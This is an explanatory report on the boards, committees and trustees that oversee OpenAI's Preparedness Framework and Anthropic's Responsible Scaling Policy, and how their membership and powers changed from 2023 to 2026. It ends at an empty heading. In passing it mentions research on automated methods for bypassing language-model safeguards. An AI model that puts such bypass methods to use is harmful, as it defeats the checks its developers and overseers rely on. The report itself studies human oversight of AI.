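# Changes in the boards, committees and trustees that oversee AI developers' safety frameworks

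## The bodies that review safety frameworks, and their powers

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out the capabilities it would consider dangerous in its models and the safeguards it will require once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies have since revised their documents, and each has a body outside day-to-day management that plays some part in overseeing its framework.

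The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of directors, reviews OpenAI's safety framework. Since October 2025 it has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI Group PBC builds and sells the models. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is also a PBC. Alongside its board, it has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect some of its directors and advise it.

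People joined and left these bodies between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026, while both frameworks changed substantially. It is hard to establish whether the two are connected. A change of members is easy to confuse with a change of powers, and neither proves that anybody examined a revision more or less closely. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust a say over who reviews its risk assessments from outside, which changed the Trust's powers regardless of who the trustees were. Evidence about scrutiny would have to come from other sources, such as a published objection or a stated reason for a vote.

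### Levels, safeguards and the right to amend

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It counts as Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one.

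Anthropic used to work in a similar way, with "AI Safety Levels" and a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, lists four capability thresholds, ranging from help with known chemical and biological weapons to the automation of AI research. For each threshold, the policy gives Anthropic's own plans and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following alone. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing how dangerous its models are and explaining whether the benefits justify the risk.

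Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and OpenAI treats the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, parts of which go beyond what the law requires. A company can therefore change one of its own rules instead of breaking it when the rule is inconvenient, so the rule constrains the company only as much as the procedure for changing it does.

Some such changes are small. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of framework versions, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained, plausibly, that the short interval pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of better ones. Still, the company loosened its own rule after missing it. The formal check was that the directors had to approve the change and the company had to consult the trustees.

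In April 2025 OpenAI undertook to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had specified none at the time, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. Ending a halt would therefore require OpenAI to write new rules. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, and had determined that a forthcoming system, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

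Outsiders also plan around these frameworks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February 2026 rewrite, thezvi complained that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle. If that is right, a reader learns more from knowing who has to agree to the next version than from the wording of any one version.

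### Approval, review and consultation

Approval is the strongest form of involvement, because the company cannot proceed unless the body agrees. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers for Risk Reports. In review, the body examines a decision and may object, but the decision stands unless someone acts to change it. OpenAI's SSC can review management's decisions and demand reports on them. Consultation only requires the company to ask for the body's views. Anthropic consults the Trust on changes to the RSP, and the board then decides. It also consults the board on the choice of external reviewers.

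The companies' own terms are looser than this. OpenAI promises its committee "visibility into processes". Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company decides at each stage of development whether its protections are sufficient, and adds that these decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" leaves open whether anyone reviewed a particular decision. Such wording could cover a thorough examination or a short briefing, so it seems safest to use the word "review" only where the body also has some means of objecting.

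A body's powers can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI (2024) set up the SSC in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. In September, the company announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee under a new chair, Zico Kolter, with authority to delay a release. Counting only the members who joined or left would miss the change in the committee's powers, which was more important than the change of chair.

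### How OpenAI amends its framework

Review at OpenAI starts with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company. OpenAI created it in the beta version of its framework in December 2023 to help management and the board prepare for safety decisions. The SAG examines the evidence on a model's capabilities, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and recommends what to do.

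Amendments to the Preparedness Framework follow the same path as model launches. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through what OpenAI calls its standard decision-making process. "OpenAI Leadership", defined in the document as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The SSC can review that decision, and the board can reverse it or order a different course if it finds this necessary.

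Under this procedure, an amendment does not need a vote of the directors. Once the chief executive accepts it, it stands unless the board reverses it, and the text does not require management to show the directors a draft before publication. The power to reverse belongs to the full board, while the committee's stated powers are to review decisions and to require reports and information. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's work as oversight of "major model releases". The committee can review revisions to the framework only because they go through the same process as releases.

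The SAG also has little power to restrain management. Management appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Management can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". This arrangement predates the committee. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a summary of the beta by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a hierarchy with the board at the top and a chief executive who appoints the advisory group for a year at a time and can override it. Version 2 kept that hierarchy.

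Since 28 May 2026 OpenAI has had a second document, which OpenAI (2026) published to show how its practices meet Californian and European law. It works with lower thresholds of harm. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* the risks in scope include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework is about the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or damage in the hundreds of billions. The procedure for changes is also more explicit:

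- A listed group of officers, among them the general counsel and the head of preparedness, or the SAG itself, may propose an update.
- The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the company needs.
- OpenAI presents material updates to the SSC, and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, "for oversight".
- It publishes a log of the changes, with reasons for the material ones, within 30 days.

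Even here, the committee receives a presentation but does not vote, and OpenAI does not specify whether the presentation comes before or after the change takes effect. But it is a definite commitment to brief the committee, and the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, contains no equivalent.

### How Anthropic amends its policy

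At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to the safety policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The RSO is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The requirement for board approval after consultation with the Trust dates from the first version in 2023. The company must publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect, and it keeps a changelog.

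On paper this is a stronger check than OpenAI's, since an amendment fails if the directors do nothing. Its strength in practice depends on the directors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of them, so one of the two people who propose a change also votes on it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) reads the company's certificate of incorporation as giving the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, as long as he sits on the board and has no conflict of interest. The RSO also makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which can change some of what a threshold means in practice without an amendment.

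Anthropic's chief executive and RSO ordinarily approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Trust. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* highlights an exception. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' systems already pose. This gives the Trust a veto when Anthropic relies on what may be the most contestable argument a developer can make. But the veto is a clause of the RSP, and the Trust only has a right to be consulted on changes to the RSP, so the board could delete the clause after hearing the trustees' views. If anything protects the veto, it is that the trustees choose some of the directors who would have to vote for the deletion.

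By July 2026 the policy had gone through nine versions, five of them since 24 February. The rule called for five consultations in under five months. In its changelog Anthropic explains what changed each time and often why, but it does not report how the directors voted, what the trustees advised or what else was said in the consultations.

### The Trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may balance profit against the public interest. The company considered this insufficient because directors are still legally answerable only to stockholders. When Anthropic presented the Trust in 2023, it described the design as a way to create "a different kind of stockholder".

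The Trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search for thoughtful people of strong character who understood the risks and benefits of AI. Their backgrounds were in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Their power comes from Class T stock, which only the Trust holds and which lets it elect and remove a number of directors. That number was to grow as the company passed time and funding milestones, and the Trust would in any event elect a majority of the board within four years. At the same time, Anthropic created a board seat for its newer investors. Anthropic must also notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

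Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the board to keep making the consequential decisions, with most directors eventually accountable to the Trust as well as to the other stockholders. The trustees therefore influence a safety framework mostly indirectly, by advising on revisions and choosing some of the directors who vote on them.

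Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and built in a way to undo it. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required share, which Anthropic did not specify, rises as the Trust's powers grow. According to loops, the certificate of incorporation contains no mechanism for overriding the Trust, so the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished as of October 2026, might bind the Trust in its choice of directors. These gaps matter for any claim about the trustees' independence. Press reports also connected special voting rights for the founders with the company's stock market flotation. The roadshow for the flotation began on 10 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*.

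### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers disclose less about who does the reviewing. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, would review and approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. The company has said that Shane Legg, one of its founders, leads that council, but the framework does not list its members. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, left the decision on a model to an unnamed leadership team. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relied on "risk owners" within the company.

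In those versions, none of the three gave a body like the SSC or the Trust a formal role in revisions. The directors of Google's parent company and of Meta are publicly known, but the frameworks gave them no role in amendments, so changes in their membership don't show how closely anyone read a revision. Outsiders cannot trace turnover in the internal groups, or in the SAG, the first body in OpenAI's review process. OpenAI publishes the SAG's terms of appointment in the Preparedness Framework but not its members' names. Outsiders can track the membership of OpenAI's board and SSC, and of Anthropic's board and Trust.

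### How a change of members could alter scrutiny

Expertise probably matters most where formal power is weakest, because a body with only a right to be consulted has to persuade. The revisions can be very technical. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, partly to specify that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross it, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. A trustee with a background in machine learning might have contested that decision, while one from public health or finance would have the same right to be consulted but might not see what to question.

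A member's independence depends on who appoints them and what they stand to lose by objecting, and it can be hard to combine with expertise. The SSC of May 2024 included OpenAI's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Few people could have known the subject better, but all five were employees judging their own company's practices. Trustees without a stake in Anthropic are freer to object, though they depend on the company for most of what they know about its models. Conflicts of interest can also leave fewer members to make a particular decision, because those with a conflict may recuse themselves.

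A newcomer who reviews a revision in the first few weeks has little to go on except management's account of it, while a member of several years may remember what the previous version promised and why. But long service can also make members deferential. OpenAI recognizes both concerns in its rules for the SAG, under which management may reappoint members for continuity but is also supposed to bring in fresh perspectives. Members of the SAG and the Trust serve one-year terms, and Anthropic issued a new version almost monthly in the first half of 2026, so a few weeks' difference in starting date can determine whether a member had any part in a given version.

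## The replacement of OpenAI's board, November 2023 to spring 2024

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, nineteen days after it confirmed a new board of three directors. Only one of them had served on the previous board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Altman got his job back four days later, and the other two directors joined after the dispute.

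### Who left and who arrived

Before the dismissal, the board had six members. Altman, chairman Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that its independent directors held no equity in the company.

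The board had three insiders and three outsiders, so the outside directors needed an insider to form a majority, which made Sutskever's part decisive. He testified in 2026 that he had spent months gathering evidence (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The directors removed Altman from his job and the board, and Brockman from the board. They expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he resigned in protest.

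Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI without getting a seat on the board. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of Altman's dismissal about a minute before the public did and soon called for changes in governance. On 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board, and on 29 November it confirmed the details. Bret Taylor became chair, with Larry Summers and D'Angelo as the other directors. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman and Brockman returned to the company without board seats.

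On 8 March 2024 the board elected Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, and Altman rejoined it. That made seven directors.

| Director | Before 17 Nov 2023 | From 29 Nov 2023 | From 8 March 2024 | Main background | Position at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Yes | No | Yes | Technology business | Chief executive |
| Greg Brockman | Yes | No | No | Technology business | Co-founder, president |
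| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | No | No | AI research | Co-founder, chief scientist |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Technology business | None |
| Tasha McCauley | Yes | No | No | Technology business | None |
| Helen Toner | Yes | No | No | AI and security policy | None |
| Bret Taylor | No | Yes | Yes | Technology business | None |
| Larry Summers | No | Yes | Yes | Government | None |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | No | No | Yes | Medicine, philanthropy | None |
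| Nicole Seligman | No | No | Yes | Law, media business | None |
| Fidji Simo | No | No | Yes | Technology business | None |

### Expertise and independence

The old board had one leading AI researcher, Sutskever, and one specialist in AI policy, Toner. OpenAI replaced neither with someone from the same field. Taylor had been joint chief executive of the software company Salesforce. 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* noted that he had also been chief technology officer of Facebook and had co-created Google Maps. Summers was a former US Treasury Secretary. In November Taylor promised a board with experience "from technology to safety to policy". The biographies of the three new directors that OpenAI (2024) published in March mention no work on AI safety or AI policy.

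The new directors had other relevant experience. Desmond-Hellmann, a physician and former head of the Gates Foundation, had led product development at the biotechnology company Genentech, and drug companies have to demonstrate a product's safety before they can sell it. Seligman had overseen legal compliance at Sony. Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, had run the Facebook app. Directors like these are probably well equipped to notice when a company skips a step in its own procedure. They would find it harder to judge whether OpenAI had set the right threshold for autonomous hacking, and would depend on staff or outside advisers for that.

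The new board was more independent of management than the old one, measured by the share of seats employees held: three of six before Altman's dismissal, none of three in December 2023 and one of seven from March 2024. But the initial board was part of the settlement that brought Altman back. In his message to staff, which OpenAI published on 29 November, he thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for working "with us" on the solution. According to a claim in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Nadella was also instrumental in choosing the new directors.

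Gizmodo described the December 2023 board as "a lot friendlier to Altman". Tech Brew, summarizing a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, reported that Altman's allies had filled the board. Friendliness is hard to verify from outside, but every director who joined after November 2023 knew that three of the four people who dismissed Altman had lost their seats within two weeks. That might make a director hesitate to overrule him, whatever their personal relationship.

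### The reasons for the dismissal

The old board said it removed Altman because it had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in exercising its responsibilities. It gave no other public reason and no examples. The complaint concerned the information reaching directors, which they need to review any safety decision.

The new board then commissioned an inquiry. A special committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. D'Angelo, who had served on the board that dismissed Altman, was not on the committee. The lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, among them members of the old board and OpenAI executives. In the summary that OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, the main findings were:

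- A breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board led to the dismissal, and the board's public statement accurately recounted its reasons.
- The old board was not acting on worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast the company was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- The directors acted in haste. They gave key stakeholders no warning, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no opportunity to answer their concerns.
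- They acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

WilmerHale thus criticized the old board's actions but did not reject its explanation. OpenAI's summary does not identify the statements or omissions that destroyed the directors' trust, so readers cannot judge how serious they were. Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODAloop (2024).

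Taylor and Summers also had a stake in the outcome, since they owed their seats to the agreement that reinstated Altman. After receiving the findings, they recommended that the full board, which then consisted of the two of them and D'Angelo, endorse his return. This does not make the findings wrong, but it makes the underlying evidence, which OpenAI has not published, more important. It is also unclear whether a full report exists. According to OODAloop, the lawyers submitted one in March 2024, but Tech Brew cites the *New Yorker*'s finding that the investigation never produced a written report.

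### What the former directors said they had not been told

More detail emerged in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial. Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, accused them of betraying its charitable mission. The jury heard testimony from witnesses including Toner and McCauley (Fortune, 2026).

"We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She described a culture in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. The news report *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists more specific complaints against him:

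- He did not inform the board of the decision to release ChatGPT to the public.
- He misled another director by attributing to McCauley an intention to remove Toner from the board. Toner had published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's safety policy.
- He did not disclose enough about his potential conflicts of interest, in the view of some directors.

The complaint about ChatGPT is the most relevant to oversight. If it is accurate, the directors had no chance to question the company's most consequential product release before it happened. The episode with Toner suggests a different problem, because directors who receive false accounts of one another's intentions will struggle to act together.

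McCauley also testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was exercising meaningful oversight of the commercial company, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. Her testimony and WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal can both be true, because the directors may have had no objection to any particular model but doubted that they would hear about a dangerous one in time.

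*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) recounts a recorded deposition in which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered no. Murati had worked under Altman and was not a director defending the decision to dismiss him. Her testimony concerns the same kind of internal review that the Preparedness Framework relies on.

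OpenAI formally answered the old board with the WilmerHale summary and the new directors' unanimous statement that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. When Musk's lawyer put the accusations to Altman in court, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of them, as Gold and Delouya reported. OpenAI denied Musk's claims and portrayed the suit as an attempt to harm a competitor. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the case was about OpenAI's turn from its charitable purpose towards profit, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told the board in 2022 and 2023.

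### What the beta framework let the board do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself or carry out AI research. OpenAI would rate each model from low to critical, before and after applying safeguards. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

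As in the later version, the chief executive made the decisions by default. The board had several ways to check them:

- The Preparedness team, the staff who ran the evaluations, sent a monthly report to the directors as well as to management and the SAG.
- The directors received documentation without having to ask for it, and could demand further reports.
- Management consulted them when it appointed members of the SAG.
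- They could request an independent audit of the evaluations.
- They could reverse a decision by management, order a different course of action, or do both.

The board's power to reverse the chief executive's decisions on releasing models attracted the most attention. The board probably had this power already, since it was OpenAI's ultimate governing body and had dismissed the chief executive a month earlier. The new clause made the power explicit, which may have made it easier to use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* presented the power as another sign that the company was empowering its directors.

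The reporting duties probably added more, because McCauley and her colleagues felt they had lacked information. A monthly report straight from the Preparedness team would let the directors compare the chief executive's account with that of the staff who had tested the models. But management, the SAG's chair or the board could change how often the reports came. If a severe risk developed quickly, the SAG's chair was supposed to coordinate an immediate response with management, but OpenAI included no instruction to alert the directors.

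OpenAI also set no waiting period for the board to examine a decision before it took effect. It illustrated the process with two hypothetical cases, one involving a model with high persuasive ability and the other a forecast of critical cyber capability. In both, the SAG and management agree on a plan, the board does not overrule them, and work proceeds. Because the board consents by not intervening, outsiders cannot tell from its silence whether the directors have examined a decision.

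The beta framework required any team proposing an amendment to write out the new text and summarize the evidence for and against it. The SAG's chair then sent the proposal to the board and to management, which made the final decision. The second version of the framework, published in April 2025, has no such requirement.

### Whether the board examined the text

OpenAI's framework included a procedure for amendments but no rule for adopting the first version, and nothing in the document indicates that the directors approved it. Three months earlier, Anthropic had required board approval for changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI called its text a beta and a "living document", which may help explain why it held no formal vote.

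The best evidence about who read the draft comes from Aleksander Madry, the head of the Preparedness team. He told Bloomberg that he and his team had worked out the details over the previous couple of months, with feedback from others within OpenAI. He did not mention the directors in the remarks Bloomberg reported. "Others within OpenAI" could include them, but more naturally describes staff.

OpenAI had announced the Preparedness team in October, so work on the framework appears to have begun under the six-member board and continued through the dismissal, the negotiations and the arrival of Taylor and Summers. D'Angelo was the only director in a position to follow it throughout. Taylor and Summers had less than three weeks between their confirmation and the framework's publication, during which they were also hiring a law firm and looking for more directors. In his messages of 29 November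 and 8 December, Taylor described the board's work on governance, recruitment and the inquiry but did not mention the framework.

No known public record shows that the board examined the beta before publication. The directors probably knew something about a document that described their own powers in such detail, but if they tested its thresholds or asked for changes, OpenAI has not disclosed it.

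The enlarged board of March 2024 inherited OpenAI's safety framework. Alongside the new appointments, it adopted governance guidelines, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline could help directors learn of problems that management had not reported, although OpenAI did not specify who would receive the calls. The board also created new committees, but OpenAI named only one, for mission and strategy. The board had no announced safety committee until 28 May, when it formed the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member.

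## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the chief executive's exit from it, 2024

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Earlier that month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the "superalignment" team they led, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024). He joined Anthropic on the day OpenAI announced the committee, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.

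The committee started with nine members, four of them directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (the chief executive). The other five were senior employees from safety, security and research. OpenAI also promised to consult outside experts and named two former officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Joyce was already advising the company on security.

At this stage the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and further developing OpenAI's processes and safeguards. OpenAI had recently begun training its next frontier model, and the training continued during the review.

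### Members from May to September

| Member | 28 May | End of June | 8 August | 16 September | Main position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Yes | Yes | No | Chair of OpenAI's board |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | OpenAI's chief executive |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chief executive of Quora |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Former general counsel of Sony |
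| Paul Nakasone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Retired US Army general |
| Zico Kolter | No | No | Yes | Chair | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Senior OpenAI staff | Five | Yes | Yes, unnamed | No | Heads of safety, security and research |

Nakasone joined the committee in June, when he became a director. On 8 August, OpenAI (2024) announced Kolter's appointment to the board and the committee. Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and has spent much of his career on the robustness of AI models. In 2023 his team developed automated methods for bypassing the safeguards of large language models. He also held posts at Bosch and at Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. Before he joined, the committee's machine learning expertise came mainly from OpenAI employees.

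On 16 September OpenAI announced a committee of four directors, with Kolter as chair. Time reported that Altman, Taylor and the staff experts had left. Nobody joined in September, as all four members had already served on the committee during its 90-day review, although Kolter arrived less than three weeks before the 90 days ended. Some coverage, such as Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*, nevertheless treated the committee as a new body.

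Six of the committee's nine members were OpenAI employees in May, and none of its four members were in September. This made the committee more independent of management, but it also removed the people who knew OpenAI's tests best. Kolter was now the only member with a research career in machine learning. OpenAI said the committee would have "regular engagement" with the safety and security teams, which would give it some access to their knowledge without giving employees a vote.

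OpenAI did not mention Altman in its September announcement, nor did it explain Taylor's departure. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, wrote that the company had "seemingly" removed Altman to address concerns about conflicts of interest. The change followed the committee's recommendations to the board, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's safety committee to oversee security practices as an independent body* (2024). Altman was a member during the review that produced them, so he may well have supported his own exit. OpenAI did not disclose whether or how the members voted.

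### A chief executive reviewing his own launches

As chief executive, Altman decided by default whether to release a model. His seat on the committee meant he could also help assess the process behind that decision, and as a member of the full board he could then consider the committee's recommendations.

The five staff members worked for Altman, so recommending against a launch he favoured would have meant contradicting their chief executive in his presence. The three members who did not work for OpenAI, Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman, made up only a third of the original committee.

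OpenAI announced on the same day that Altman was leaving the committee and that the committee could delay releases. The power to delay releases made his exit more necessary, because members who can stop a launch may have to overrule the chief executive. The case for including him is much stronger on a committee that only advises, since he knows how the company works and can make sure that it carries out the recommendations.

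On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2024) suggested that Altman's part in overseeing the committee could attract scrutiny, given the complaints about safety at the company. SiliconANGLE described the panel as consisting entirely of OpenAI insiders and reported fears that it would provide little or no independent oversight. IT Brew's description, "mostly OpenAI executives", is more accurate, since SiliconANGLE's fits only if outside directors count as insiders. IT Brew also relayed TechCrunch's complaint that OpenAI had not explained how large its group of outside experts would be or how much influence they would have over the committee.

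Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan raised a more personal conflict in a letter to Altman on 8 August, the day Kolter joined. Drawing on press reports, Warren and Trahan (2024) put his investments at $2.8 billion or more and pointed out that they included startups doing business with OpenAI. They gave two examples:

- Altman controlled 7.6% of Reddit. When OpenAI announced a deal to train its models on Reddit's content, Reddit's share price rose by 10.5% and his stake gained $69 million.
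- He had invested more than $1 million in Rain AI, a chip developer. OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips.

Warren and Trahan argued that these interests might strengthen his incentive to release products as fast as possible. The connection is rather indirect, since the Reddit deal, for example, raised the value of his shares without OpenAI having to launch anything early. A chief executive's responsibility for growth is a more direct reason to favour a launch, and it would apply even to one with no outside investments.

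### Questions from Congress and OpenAI's answer

Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King had written to Altman on 22 July with twelve questions about safety and employment practices (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI planned to involve independent experts in its safety testing and in its governance, "such as in its safety and security committee". They also asked whether independent experts could test models before release and whether OpenAI would give government agencies its next model for testing before deployment.

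The Decoder reported that OpenAI then posted several statements on X about the committee and the Preparedness Framework, possibly in response to the letter. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied formally on 31 July. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he pointed to the committee's ongoing review. He also said that OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years, and that it would not enforce most of its non-disparagement agreements with current and former employees.

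The senators had asked about independent experts, and OpenAI's reference to a committee dominated by employees was a weak answer. Kolter's appointment eight days later was a better answer, but OpenAI may already have been recruiting him when the senators wrote, so the timing does not prove that they influenced the decision.

Warren and Trahan requested a flowchart of OpenAI's safety review, showing which decision-makers could veto a release and when somebody could overrule them. They also asked whether the company's audit committee or anyone else had required Altman to sell investments or recuse himself from decisions. They cited, among other reasons, a former employee's account that safety work was "rushed and not very solid" because the company wanted to meet a shipping date.

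Kwon had told the senators that a "Deployment Safety Board" would approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. In their letter, Warren and Trahan also asked what the threshold was and how the board made its decisions. The decision process in OpenAI's beta framework does not include this board.

In its September announcement, OpenAI did part of what they had asked by identifying a committee of directors with authority to delay a release. The announcement did not mention the Deployment Safety Board or specify when Altman would have to recuse himself.

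### What the 90-day review recommended

The 90 days ended on 26 August. OpenAI published the committee's recommendations three weeks later, after the full board had reviewed them, and said it was adopting them. They fell into five areas:

- **Governance:** OpenAI would turn the committee into an independent oversight committee of the board.
- **Security:** It would divide sensitive information more strictly within the company and add staff for round-the-clock security operations. It was also considering an industry centre where AI companies could share intelligence about threats.
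- **Transparency:** It would look for more ways to explain its safety work, beyond the system cards it already published with its models.
- **Outside collaboration:** It would look for more opportunities for independent testing and work with government agencies.
- **A common framework for launches:** It would bring its safety and security processes together, with defined criteria for a successful launch.

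Much of this was vague or had already started. OpenAI had reached its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on 29 August, before it published the recommendations. The commitment to "more ways" of sharing safety work was too imprecise to check a year later. The governance changes were more concrete, because outsiders could see who had left the committee and what powers OpenAI said the committee now had.

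OpenAI published only its own account of the recommendations, in a short post. In May it had promised to report on "adopted recommendations", a phrase that would have allowed it to leave out any the board rejected. There is no sign that the board rejected any, but readers cannot compare the post with the committee's original text.

### The power to delay a release

From September the committee's job was to oversee the safety and security processes for developing and deploying models. Company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. It would also receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on the results of post-release monitoring. The committee could delay a launch until its safety concerns were addressed.

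This increased the committee's powers, though the board as a whole gained less, since it could already reverse a decision to release a model. The committee, which no longer included the chief executive, now had the specific job of reviewing launches and an explicit right to delay them. Four people who expect a briefing before each major release are probably more likely to intervene than a full board with many other duties.

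It was not clear whether the committee could delay a release on its own. In September OpenAI said that the committee would exercise oversight "along with the full board", including the authority to delay a release. This could mean that either body could stop a launch, or that they had to act together, in which case Altman could take part in the decision as a director. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published in February 2025, attributes the authority to the committee without mentioning the full board. That supports the first reading, but it is a one-sentence summary, not a rule of procedure.

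OpenAI did not define a "major" release, specify how long before a launch the briefing had to happen, or explain who decided when a concern had been resolved. It also did not say what would happen if the four members split evenly.

The power was also weaker than a requirement for approval, because OpenAI did not say that the committee had to vote for a model before its release. Members therefore had to become worried enough to act, and early enough. The authority covered releases. OpenAI also gave the committee oversight of development processes, but did not mention any authority to stop a training run or the use of a model inside the company.

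### What Altman's exit left unchanged

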